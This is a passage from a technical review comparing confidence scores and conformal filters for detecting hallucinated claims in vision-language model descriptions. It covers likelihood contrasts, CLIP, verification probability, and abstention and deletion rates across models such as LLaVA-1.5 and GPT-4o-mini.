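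The difference may subtract too much. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* considers the case where the language prior, meaning the probability of a text before anyone looks at the image, is flatter in the test data than in the training data. If flattening raises the prior to the power $1-a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, Bayes' rule ranks claims about one image by

$$\log p(c \mid X, V) - a \log p(c \mid X).$$

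Plain likelihood corresponds to $a = 0$ and the full difference to $a = 1$.

Xu and colleagues change the score in two ways. They divide the log probability by the number of tokens, which gives the mean $\ell(V) = \frac{1}{m}\log p(c \mid X, V)$, and they replace the image with a black rectangle of the same size instead of leaving it out:

$$s_{\text{blank}} = \ell(V) - \ell(V_{\text{black}}).$$

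Nobody can compute an average over all possible images, so the black rectangle serves as a substitute that takes little computation. *VLIS* (2023) had already used one black and one white image for this purpose when generating text. It also considers training a separate text-only model on the same data, but that may not estimate the average accurately either.

### How a fluent false claim gets a high likelihood

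This example uses two claims about the photograph of the dog. In the photograph, a bicycle leans against a tree and nobody sits on the bench. The probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| True claim | With image | Without image | False claim | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bicycle | 0.1 | 0.01 | man | 0.1 | 0.2 |
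| leans | 0.2 | 0.05 | sits | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| against | 0.9 | 0.9 | on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | the | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tree | 0.3 | 0.1 | bench | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Multiplying each column and taking natural logarithms gives the scores:

| Score | Bicycle (true) | Man (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability without image | −11.40 | −5.63 |
| Log probability with image | −6.61 | −5.22 |
| Mean log probability with image | −1.10 | −0.87 |
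| Difference, sum | 4.79 | 0.41 |
| Difference, mean | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The false claim has the higher likelihood even with the image, because people often sit on benches, which makes the sentence easy to predict. The image makes the true claim 120 times as probable and the false one 1.5 times as probable, so subtracting the text-only score from the score with the image ranks them correctly. In this example, subtracting about a quarter of the text-only score ($a > 0.24$) would be enough.

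The false claim's difference is still above zero. The image halves the probability of "man" but triples that of "bench", because it does show a bench. Correct parts can raise a false claim's score, which is one reason to split descriptions into very small claims.

A claim's length also affects its score. Suppose the model had written "Behind the bench, a bicycle leans against the trunk of a tree", with 12 tokens and the same mean log probability as the shorter bicycle claim, −1.10. The sum would fall from −6.6 to −13.2, so a threshold of −10 would delete the longer claim and keep the shorter one, although both are true. A threshold on the mean would treat them alike, but a single mistake lowers the mean less in a longer claim. Halving the probability of one word lowers it by 0.12 in a six-token claim and by only 0.06 in a 12-token one.

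### Similarity, hidden layers and a direct question

CLIP, BiomedCLIP and LayoutLMv3 each turn the image and the claim into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between the lists. These scores can be computed without access to the model that wrote the description, so they also work for models whose internal values are secret.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues define semantic stability from the model's hidden states, the numerical representations that each layer passes to the next. For each token of a claim, they average the hidden states over the last four layers to get $\bar h_t^{\text{late}}$, and over the eight layers before those to get $\bar h_t^{\text{mid}}$. The score is the average similarity:

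$$S_{\text{sem}}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \cos\!\left(\bar h_t^{\text{mid}}, \bar h_t^{\text{late}}\right).$$

The idea comes from earlier findings that representations drift in the final layers when a model produces false statements.

For verification probability, they show the model the image and the claim, ask "is the following statement true?" and request a Yes or No. The score is

$$S_{\text{prob}}(c) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

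Asking the model a question with two possible answers about each claim avoids a basic weakness of likelihood, which is that probability is split between different wordings. When the model writes a description, "A dog is asleep", "A puppy is sleeping" and "There is a sleeping dog" may each get little probability even if all are true. The question takes one extra pass through the model per claim, and the developer needs to see the probabilities of the answer tokens.

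### Results for claims of every kind

Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared four scores on the claims in their calibration sets, each drawn from 400 responses. The table gives AUROC.

| Task | Model | CLIP | Token probability | Semantic stability | Verification probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.819 |
| Photographs | Phi-3.5-vision | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.763 |
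| Photographs | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.716 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.527 | 0.739 |
| Photographs | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.516 | 0.605 | 0.566 | 0.699 |
| Birds, cars and dogs | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.536 | 0.765 |
| Birds, cars and dogs | Phi-3.5-vision | 0.536 | 0.583 | 0.530 | 0.770 |
| Invoices | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.493 | 0.575 | 0.728 |
| Invoices | Phi-3.5-vision | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.677 |

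Verification probability is best in all nine rows, usually by a wide margin. On photographs, its lead is smallest for Qwen3-VL-8B, where it ranks about 70 of every 100 pairs correctly and token probability ranks 60 or 61 correctly.

On photographs, CLIP tells true claims from false ones well above chance only for claims written by LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues suggest that other models write longer and more detailed claims, which CLIP captures less well. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) also finds limited success with CLIP on LLaVA-1.5 and attributes this to CLIP's difficulty with several objects in one image. CLIP gives a single similarity value for the whole picture, so a correct detail about a small object may barely affect it.

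Semantic stability barely separates true claims from false ones. On photographs, LLaVA-1.5's true claims score only slightly higher on average than its false ones. With thousands of claims, this small difference is statistically significant ($p \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$), but it is almost useless for filtering. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, false claims score slightly higher on average than true ones.

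The choice of layers also matters. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried an earlier version that compared the second quarter of the network with the last quarter. It raised AUROC from 0.530 to 0.628 for Phi-3.5-vision on invoices, but AUROC fell to 0.471 for LLaVA-1.5 on birds, cars and dogs. They chose the later layers because these gave the right direction in all six settings they compared, which didn't include Llama. They report this comparison on calibration claims. If it decided their choice, the score wasn't strictly fixed before calibration, though choosing between two versions probably has little effect.

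On invoices, LLaVA-1.5's token probability averages 0.242 for true claims and 0.260 for false ones. This may be because correct invoice numbers and amounts, predicted digit by digit, are harder to predict than a wrong but ordinary-sounding field name.

The token probabilities in the table are computed for the claim's tokens inside the verification prompt, where the model reads the claim as part of a question. Atabuzzaman and colleagues describe them as generation-time confidence, but they are not the probabilities with which the model wrote its description. The table's caption mentions log probabilities, which cannot be positive, but the published averages are positive, so they are presumably ordinary probabilities. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the scores that Li and colleagues define.

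### One threshold for all images

Two examples from LLaVA-1.5 show how verification probability scores true and false claims. One photograph shows three baseball players. All four true claims score between 0.947 and 0.972, while the false claim that each player holds a bat scores 0.619 and a false claim about camaraderie scores 0.882. The other photograph shows a pizza on a table. Four true claims score between 0.827 and 0.967, and the two false ones, about cups and a person in the background, score 0.696 and 0.385.

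Within each image, every true claim scores higher than every false one. Across the two images, however, the false claim about camaraderie (0.882) scores higher than a true claim about the cosy atmosphere around the pizza (0.827). A filter uses one threshold for all images, so it needs scores that are comparable between images. At the calibrated threshold of 0.940, it deletes the true claim about the atmosphere and another true claim about a wine glass on the table (0.927).

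### Results for claims about objects

Xu and colleagues tested likelihood on a much narrower task. For each COCO image, they built claims such as "there is a kite" about objects listed in the annotations and objects not listed. On 1,440 such claims, half of them true, LLaVA-1.5's mean log probability reached an AUROC of 0.808. Subtracting the score for a black image raised the AUROC to 0.838.

This puts only three more pairs in 100 in the right order, though Xu and colleagues call it far better. Adding five crops of the image and taking the highest likelihood raised AUROC further, to 0.879. In a separate comparison on 360 claims, averaging across crops gave a lower AUROC (0.817) than taking the highest value (0.842), because most crops miss the object in question.

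On the same 360 claims, they also tried their own implementations of the scores from ConfLVLM:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log probability with image, minus log probability without | 0.769 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.785 |
| Log probability with image | 0.795 |
| Mean log probability with image, minus the same with a black image | 0.807 |

Subtracting the text-only score made the ranking worse here, unlike in the invented example. This may be because a question about an image, with no image supplied, is an unfamiliar input for the model, which makes its probabilities a poor baseline. But the differences are small, and with only 360 claims the order of neighbouring scores is uncertain. If half of the claims are true, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02.

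The black-image score also depends strongly on the model. Xu and colleagues tested it on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in an image. The absent objects in these questions are chosen at random, are common in the data set ("popular"), or often appear with the objects shown ("adversarial").

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
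| InternVL2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The basic score is barely better than chance on LLaVA-NeXT, so good results on LLaVA-1.5 don't justify using it on a related model without testing it first. Adding crops improved results in all 12 cases and helped most where the basic score did worst. On random objects, crops raised the result for LLaVA-NeXT from 0.56 to 0.72.

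Another experiment tested whether a claim's likelihood depends on the object it describes. Covering the object in 800 images lowered the mean log probability of the true claim about it by 0.109 on average, while covering an equally large irrelevant area did not lower it. But covering the object had a larger effect than covering the irrelevant area in only 67% of images. The method would also be hard to use as a score, because the experiment took the objects' positions from annotations, which a new image doesn't have.

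### Mirror images for left and right

Replacing the image with a black rectangle doesn't help to check whether a ball is to the left or right of a person. Both objects are in the picture, so the replacement makes the correct and the reversed claim less probable by similar amounts. On 996 claims of this kind, half of them reversed, the black-image score had an AUROC of 0.574 and plain likelihood had 0.567.

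Xu and colleagues therefore compare the image with its mirror image:

$$s_{\text{mirror}} = \ell(V) - \ell(V_{\text{mirrored}}).$$

Mirroring the image turns a true claim about left and right into a false one, so the claim's likelihood should fall and its score should be positive. A false claim becomes true, so its score should be negative. The average score was +0.034 for true claims and −0.066 for false ones, and AUROC rose to 0.765.

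The same idea failed for "above" and "below". Turning the image upside down gave an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the model's unfamiliarity with upside-down scenes. For the method to work, the altered image has to reverse the truth of the claim and still look like an ordinary picture. Invoices would presumably fail even for "left" and "right", because mirrored text is hard to read.

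For counts, relative size, colour and the pairing of colours with objects, the black-image score stayed between 0.50 and 0.58, and none of the tested alterations helped. A developer who uses different alterations for different types of claim also has to identify each claim's type, then either put the scores on a common scale or calibrate a separate threshold for each type.

### Why the likelihood results differ

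Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.808 for LLaVA-1.5's likelihoods, while Atabuzzaman and colleagues found 0.611. The gap depends on how the two tests obtain their false claims. The first test has equal numbers of true and false claims, but this alone can't explain the gap, because AUROC compares one true claim with one false claim, and adding more false claims of the same kind leaves its expected value unchanged.

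When researchers randomly choose objects that aren't in the image, their choices are often implausible, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. The false claims in a model's own description are ones to which it assigned enough probability to generate them, so a test on these claims leaves out the easiest false ones. The POPE results are consistent with this, as LLaVA-1.5's AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.73 when the absent objects become more plausible.

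The second difference is the type of claim. Results for LLaVA-1.5 from several tests can be arranged accordingly:

| Claims | Likelihood | Black-image score |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, chosen by researchers | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| Objects, mentioned in the model's own captions | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| Every kind, from the model's own descriptions | 0.611 | – |
| Left or right, chosen by researchers | 0.567 | 0.574 |

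The 0.724 comes from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, which uses only the probability of the first token of each object's name. The 0.769 comes from Xu and colleagues' test on 1,563 captions. The rows also differ in images, prompts and labels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of each factor. Still, they suggest that the source and type of claim both matter, and that 0.808 is a poor predictor of how well likelihood would perform in a filter for complete descriptions.

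Verification probability shows a similar gap. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B whether each object in their own captions was in the image. The probability of "yes" had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95 on these object claims, compared with 0.819 and 0.699 for the same models on claims of every kind. A limited search found no published test that compares this probability with the black-image score on the same claims.

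### A baseline that ignores the image

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* uses this tendency to build a score from nothing but the position of an object's first token. On captions of 5,000 COCO images, this score beats token likelihood for all six models tested:

| Model | Token likelihood | Position alone |
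|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.811 | 0.885 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.724 | 0.834 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.722 | 0.832 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.654 | 0.722 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.643 | 0.770 |

Some scores that seem better also largely measure position. Two scores based on attention (how strongly a token draws on other parts of the input) average 0.813 and 0.812 over the six models, against 0.797 for position. To test this, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object or replaced them with uninformative text of the same kind. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the resulting drop in one score and 98% in the other.

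A claim filter could use a claim's position in the description in the same way. But position contains no information about the image, and the scores that rely on it fell almost to chance with one prompt. A new score based on a model's internal signals therefore needs to outperform position before its AUROC counts as evidence that it detects visual errors.

### Confident mistakes

Two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently in a strict filter. Suppose two scores both have an AUROC of 0.9. The first ranks 10% of false claims above every true claim and the remaining 90% below every true claim, so a filter can't keep any true claims without also keeping that 10% of false ones. The second ranks all false claims above the lowest 10% of true claims and below the rest, so a filter can remove every false claim and still keep 90% of the true ones.

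Verification probability shares some of the first score's weakness. Wang and Lai found that when models were asked about objects they had invented, they still answered yes for 38% to 56% of them, and the probabilities overlapped those for real objects. Including the model's earlier caption in the question lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.027, so it is better to ask about each object without the caption.

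The probabilities also differ in scale between models. Rejecting 35% of object mentions requires a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Calibrating each model separately solves this. But many of Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities are so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 at ordinary numerical precision, and a filter has to keep or delete all the tied mentions together. Wang and Lai avoid these ties by calculating with double precision.

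Hidden states can help identify some of the remaining mistakes. Wang and Lai combine four internal signals into provisional labels, train a simple classifier on the hidden states using these instead of human labels, and then merge its ranking with that of the yes-probability. One signal measures how far visual information has faded by the time the model names the object, and its AUROC is 0.72 on LLaVA-1.5 but 0.51 on Qwen3-VL-8B. Another measures how unusual the object's representation is, and its AUROC is 0.53 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 on Qwen3-VL-8B, so neither signal works alone on both models.

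Merging the rankings raises AUROC from 0.90–0.95 to 0.92–0.96. The gain is larger among claims with similar yes-probabilities, where AUROC rises from 0.50–0.77 to 0.65–0.86. These results cover only objects, and the provisional labels come from signals whose usefulness for colours, counts and positions is unknown.

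## How much each score removes at the same target

Calibration brings every confidence score to the same coverage, so scores can be compared directly by calibrating each one separately, with the same target and tolerance, and examining the claims that remain. On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of photographs, the filter by Li and colleagues reaches 90% coverage by deleting about nine claims in ten, and most of the deleted claims are true.

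### Three measures of cost

The easiest way to measure what a filter loses is the share of claims it removes, but that share mixes true claims with false ones. If a third of a model's claims are false, a filter that removes a third of all claims could be removing exactly the false ones or choosing at random. The share of true claims kept distinguishes these two cases.

The abstention rate also shows how the deletions are spread across descriptions. Suppose ten descriptions contain ten true claims each. One filter removes five true claims from every description, and another removes all the claims from five descriptions and none from the rest. Both keep half of the true claims, but the second leaves half of its users with nothing to read.

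All three measures depend heavily on the target, so they can rank scores only at the same coverage and tolerance. Using the CLIP score, the filter deletes about half of GPT-4o-mini's claims at a 70% target and more than four fifths at 90%.

### CLIP and its relatives against likelihood

On LLaVA-1.5's photograph descriptions, both versions of CLIP removed a smaller share of claims than the three likelihood scores and left fewer responses empty. Li and colleagues find this notable because LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP model as its image encoder, yet its token probabilities separate true from false claims less efficiently. They suspect that the training step that teaches the language model to use the encoder's visual features is deficient.

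CLIP's advantage was weaker or absent for the other three models. This agrees with CLIP's AUROC on photographs, which is well above chance only for LLaVA-1.5's claims. Li and colleagues published the comparison as curves without percentages, so the size of the advantage on LLaVA-1.5 is unclear.

On X-ray reports by MAIRA-2, BiomedCLIP had the lowest removal and abstention rates of all the scores. Judging by the range of the plot's axis, though, every score removed more than 85% of the claims, even at a target of 60%. Removal was this high partly because the labelling of X-ray claims is strict. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 3 cut abstention by more than half, but a tolerance of 3 also allows a report that contradicts the physician once.

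For LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions of invoices, LayoutLMv3 preserved "approximately 10% more content" than the likelihood scores at a 60% target ($\alpha = 0.4$). This probably means ten percentage points. The axis again suggests that every score removed more than three quarters of the claims, so a relative gain of 10% would be only two or three points, which Li and colleagues would be unlikely to call significant. They give no figure for this gain at a 90% target.

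The paper attributes the success of BiomedCLIP and LayoutLMv3 to how they were trained. Small models that only judge whether a text matches an image are easier to optimise than large models that write text, and may learn useful representations more efficiently.

### What a recall of 95.3% costs

Li and colleagues report a true positive rate of 95.3% for LLaVA-1.5 in their abstract. This is the share of false claims that the filter removes at a 90% target and zero tolerance, with the larger CLIP version as the score. A filter that deletes every claim would reach 100%, so the rate means little without the number of true claims lost.

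Li and colleagues don't state that number, but their other results determine it approximately. Let $b$ be the share of claims that are false before filtering, $R$ the recall and $P$ the precision. The deleted false claims make up $Rb$ of all claims and $P$ of the deleted ones, so the share of all claims deleted is

$$D = \frac{Rb}{P} = b\,\frac{2R - F_1}{F_1}.$$

For LLaVA-1.5, $b$ is about 0.3286 (derived earlier from the random-deletion results), $R$ is 0.953 and $F_1$ is 0.504, so $D \approx 0.3286 \times 1.402 / 0.504 \approx 0.91$. The table applies the same formula to the other models and settings:

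| Model | False before filtering | Deleted: target 90%, tolerance 0 | Deleted: target 90%, tolerance 2 | Deleted: target 70%, tolerance 0 | Deleted: target 70%, tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33% | 91% | 82% | 76% | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 25% | 93% | 81% | 80% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 16% | 93% | 82% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 84% | 52% | 49% | 0% |

Rounding in the published figures could change the values for the strictest setting by two or three percentage points. Filtering with a perfect score would never require deleting more than the share in the first column.

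At the strictest setting, the filter keeps about 10% of LLaVA-1.5's true claims, 7% of Phi's and Llama's, and 16% of GPT-4o-mini's. It removes most of GPT-4o-mini's true claims even though 95% of that model's claims are true. The filter has to clean up four fifths of the flawed descriptions, and because its score hardly distinguishes the false claim from the claims around it, it can only do so by deleting most of the text.

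LLaVA-1.5 makes more false claims than Phi or Llama but loses slightly less of its text at the strictest setting, probably because CLIP ranks LLaVA's claims better. At a target of 70% and a tolerance of 2, the order reverses because far fewer of Llama's descriptions need correction.

### A baseline that meets the same target

Li and colleagues emphasise that their filter's recall on LLaVA-1.5 is about nine times that of their baseline, which deletes 10% of claims at random, but the filter also deletes about nine times as many claims. Deleting 91% of the claims at random would give a recall of about 91%.

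The F1 score doesn't help much either. A filter that deletes every claim has a recall of 1 and a precision of $b$, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$. The next table compares the filter with two procedures that ignore the image.

| Model | Recall, CLIP filter | Recall, random deletion of equally many claims | F1, CLIP filter | F1, deleting every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95.3% | 91% | 0.504 | 0.495 |
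| Phi-3.5-vision | 94.5% | 93% | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 93.6% | 93% | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0% | 84% | 0.100 | 0.099 |

LLaVA-1.5 is the only model for which the difference in recall is larger than the possible rounding error. About 18% of its surviving claims are false, compared with 33% of the original ones, although rounding means the 18% could be anywhere from about 14% to 27%. For the other three models, the published figures don't establish that the surviving claims are more reliable than the deleted ones. In those cases, the filter may reach its target almost entirely by leaving less text that could contain an error.

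Another reason deleting 10% of the claims is a poor baseline is that it falls far short of 90% coverage. Even if every flawed description by LLaVA-1.5 contained just one false claim, removing a tenth of those false claims would raise coverage only from 12% to 21%.

A fair baseline gives every claim a random score and then calibrates the threshold to the same target, as Mohri and Hashimoto did for text. The expected cost of such a score is easy to work out. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold $t$ deletes each claim with probability $t$, so a response with $k$ false claims becomes free of errors with probability $t^k$. If $q$ is the share of unfiltered responses with an error, then

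$$\text{coverage} = (1-q) + q\,E\big[t^k\big],$$

where the average runs over the flawed responses. The required threshold is lowest if each of them contains a single false claim. For LLaVA-1.5, this gives $t \approx 89\%$. It can't be higher than if every flawed response contained the average number of false claims, because $t^k$ is a convex function of $k$. With about eight claims per description and a third of them false, the average is about three per flawed response, which gives $t \approx 96\%$.

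A random score would therefore delete between 89% and 96% of LLaVA-1.5's claims, while CLIP deletes about 91%. For GPT-4o-mini, a random score would delete between 80% and 92%, because the average loss of a flawed description is about 2.6 and each false claim adds at least 1. CLIP deletes 84% of GPT-4o-mini's claims.

Both of CLIP's results fall inside the random score's range. At best, CLIP's removal rate is roughly five percentage points lower than the random score's on LLaVA-1.5 and eight points lower on GPT-4o-mini. CLIP's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5 is well above chance, so the score must be useful there, but the published averages don't show how much it reduces removal at a 90% target. Li and colleagues could settle this without new labels by running random scores through their existing calibration code.

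Their closest equivalent, the text-only likelihood, also ignores the image, but it isn't random. If false claims tend to be more fluent than true ones, it could perform worse than chance.

### Errors in the descriptions that still contain text

Because empty responses count as acceptable, all the remaining errors fall on the readers who receive some text. Atabuzzaman and colleagues list the abstention rate of ConfLVLM for three of the models in the photograph test, and Li and colleagues give the share of all responses with an error. Dividing the second number by the share of non-empty responses gives the error rate that readers would see:

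| Model | Empty after filtering | All responses with an error | Non-empty responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 10.2% | about 24% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 65% | 9.4% | about 27% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 51% | 10.5% | about 21% |

The last column combines tables from two papers. The error rates are averages over 50 random splits, and the abstention rates may come from different splits, so the results are approximate.

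A user who asks for 90% coverage would thus find an error in roughly a quarter of the non-empty descriptions. That is still far less than the 79% to 88% of unfiltered descriptions that contain one, but the filtered descriptions are also much shorter. If LLaVA-1.5 makes about eight claims per photograph and the filter deletes 91% of them, the average non-empty description contains only one or two claims.

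*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a study of text-only systems from March 2026, defines measures that would make such results visible:

- The non-empty rate is 100% minus the abstention rate.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of those non-empty responses in which every claim is true.
- Power is the average proportion of true claims that the filter keeps.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of responses that contain enough correct information to answer the user's question.

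For ConfLVLM on LLaVA-1.5, the first two are about 43% and 76%. The last is harder to apply to image descriptions because "Provide a detailed description" has no single correct answer. A developer could instead write questions about each image and check whether the filtered description still answers them. No experiment with ConfLVLM or IntroConformal includes this check.

A response can fail the sufficiency test because the model never wrote the answer or because the filter deleted it. The study separates these causes with a conditional version of the test that includes only responses that were sufficient before filtering, so a low result points to the filter.

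The study tested these measures on short biographies, competition mathematics and questions typed into a search engine. In each case the system also received a reference text with the necessary information, so an empty answer meant that the system had failed, not that the question was unanswerable. At high targets, filtering often produced empty or uninformative answers, and power was limited for every score.

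Larger scoring models weren't reliably better at preserving sufficient answers. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. Asking the scoring model for a number instead of a yes or no and averaging several of its answers helped. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help consistently.

A small model trained to judge whether a document supports a sentence matched or beat the ratings by large language models, similar to the results with BiomedCLIP and LayoutLMv3. According to the study, the small model needs more than 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, one of the large scorers. But the study's estimates for the same number of tokens are $4.9 \times 10^{11}$ operations for the small model and $1.44 \times 10^{13}$ for gpt-oss-20b, a factor of about 29. That is still a large reduction for a filter that has to score every claim.

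### Asking the model instead of CLIP

Verification probability, the score that comes from asking the model whether its claim is true, leaves far fewer responses empty. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report these abstention rates, with CLIP as the score in the ConfLVLM column:

| Task | Model | ConfLVLM (CLIP) | Token probability | Semantic stability | Verification probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
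| Photographs | LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 74% | 64% | 25% |
| Photographs | Phi-3.5-vision | 65% | 64% | 65% | 23% |
| Photographs | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 51% | 64% | 73% | 13% |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 53% | 61% | 0% |
| Photographs | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Birds, cars and dogs | LLaVA-1.5 | 61% | 83% | 91% | 78% |
| Birds, cars and dogs | Phi-3.5-vision | 63% | 77% | 88% | 8% |
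| Invoices | LLaVA-1.5 | 77% | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Invoices | Phi-3.5-vision | 68% | 88% | 87% | 53% |

Verification probability has the lowest rate in eight of the nine rows. The exception is LLaVA-1.5 on birds, cars and dogs, where the average share of false claims on the test set was 0.003. Since the calibration aims for about 0.046, the threshold was much stricter than necessary for those test images.

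On photographs, using verification probability instead of ConfLVLM raises F1 from 0.504 to 0.581 for LLaVA-1.5, from 0.401 to 0.450 for Phi, and from 0.269 to 0.302 for Llama. These gains matter more than the small differences in recall, because ConfLVLM has almost the same F1 as a filter that deletes everything.

ConfLVLM's abstention rates aren't directly comparable with those for verification probability, because ConfLVLM promises coverage while IntroConformal limits the average share of false claims. Part of the difference in abstention could come from the type of promise rather than the score.

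The two filters are easier to compare on LLaVA-1.5, because they reached nearly the same coverage on 100 photographs (91% for IntroConformal and 90% for ConfLVLM). IntroConformal's verification probability left 25% of responses empty, while ConfLVLM's CLIP score left 57% empty. About 9 of IntroConformal's 75 non-empty responses (12%) would contain an error, about half of ConfLVLM's rate.

Two figures in this comparison are hard to reconcile. Nine flawed responses contain at least nine surviving false claims, but IntroConformal's recall of 97.4% means that only 2.6% of the false claims survived. For both figures to hold, the 100 descriptions would need at least 340 false claims. Li and colleagues report 788 claims for their comparison, and only about 260 of those would be false if a third were. The test sets may differ, or the two measures may average over claims and responses in different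 ways. This discrepancy is too small to explain the difference between 57% and 25%, but it leaves the exact error rate among non-empty responses uncertain.

Comparing only token probability and verification probability, without ConfLVLM, is cleaner because both scores were calibrated the same way and tested on the same claims. Their ratios of recall to precision therefore give their relative deletion rates without assuming what share of claims are false. On photographs, verification probability deletes 15% fewer claims than token probability for LLaVA-1.5, 10% fewer for Phi, 17% fewer for Llama, and 37% and 40% fewer for the two Qwen models.

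In these results, whether a small dedicated model scores claims better than a large generative one depends on how the generative model is used. CLIP does better than LLaVA-1.5's likelihood but worse than LLaVA-1.5's answer to a direct question about the claim. Asking LLaVA-1.5 is presumably slower, since it is much larger than CLIP.

### Correction methods without an adjustable target

On the same 100 photographs, other methods left far more responses with an error than either conformal filter. Li and colleagues first compared ConfLVLM only with Woodpecker, and later added three more methods. Their recall of false claims was as follows:

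| Method | False claims found |
|---|---|
| IntroConformal | 97.4% |
| ConfLVLM | 95.3% |
| Woodpecker | 59.1% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 41.1–41.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 33.0–35.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute Woodpecker's low recall partly to its object detector, GroundingDINO, which often reports objects that aren't there, so an object invented by the vision-language model can match a false detection. They also point out that Woodpecker outputs only match or no match, so a user can't make it stricter. Its dependence on external models makes it hard to apply to X-rays or invoices.

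The two contrastive methods change how a model chooses its next word and don't normally judge finished claims. Li and colleagues used them to predict whether each claim was true, following the set-up of the original papers. This doesn't measure how many errors the methods would prevent while the model writes.

Chain-of-Verification and verification probability are based on almost the same question, but Chain-of-Verification's recall is 37.0% and IntroConformal's is 97.4%. If the model answers yes whenever "Yes" is more likely than "No", Chain-of-Verification amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on verification probability. LLaVA-1.5's false claims have an average verification probability of 0.66, according to Atabuzzaman and colleagues, so many of them would pass. IntroConformal's calibrated threshold is 0.940. Much of its higher recall therefore comes from applying a stricter threshold to a similar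 judgement, which also deletes more true claims.

Neither paper reports how many true claims the four correction methods lose, so the comparison covers only how well they remove errors. Comparing Woodpecker with a looser setting of ConfLVLM is more informative. At a target of 70% and a tolerance of 2, ConfLVLM finds 63.7% of LLaVA-1.5's false claims and leaves 46% of responses free of errors, close to Woodpecker's 59.1% and 41%. By the calculation above, ConfLVLM loses about 45% of the true claims at this setting. If Woodpecker loses many fewer, it is the more efficient filter at this level of strictness, even though it has no guarantee.

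### Resampling instead of deleting

Every filter discussed so far can only shorten what the model wrote. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, propose choosing among complete responses instead. They argue that deletion can leave incoherent or incomplete text, especially when later claims depend on earlier ones. Repairing that text with a language model risks adding false claims.

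Their method gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to be true if all the earlier claims are true. The score of the whole response is the product

$$S(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} s_i,$$

and a response qualifies if $S(y) \ge \tau$. The system then draws from the model's own distribution over responses, restricted to those that qualify. If the scores were perfectly calibrated probabilities, a threshold of $1 - \alpha$ would suffice. Real scores aren't, so the method chooses $\tau$ from labelled data.

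Multiplying the claim scores penalises long responses. Five claims that each score 0.98 give a product of 0.90, but ten give 0.82. A strict threshold would therefore favour shorter descriptions even when every claim is equally well supported.

For some prompts, almost no response may qualify. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add an explicit refusal with a small fixed probability $\beta$ and give it the highest possible score. If a share $r$ of the model's responses qualify, the probability of a refusal is

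$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,r}.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, for example, the system refuses about 5% of the time if a fifth of the model's responses qualify, and about 91% of the time if only one in a thousand does. A refusal plays the same role as the empty response in a claim filter, so a fair evaluation would have to count refusals too.

Calibration draws several responses to each labelled prompt and calculates the average loss of the ones that qualify at each threshold. This average can rise when a stricter threshold removes a correct response and leaves an incorrect one, so the method makes it monotone, much like the repair for non-monotone losses in claim filters. The resulting bound on the average loss holds when the response is chosen from a finite set of samples. Emmenegger and colleagues show that, as the number of samples grows, the risk for sampling from the model's full distribution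 approaches the same level. If the loss is 1 for a response with any false claim and 0 otherwise, limiting the average loss to 0.1 is the same as requiring 90% coverage at zero tolerance.

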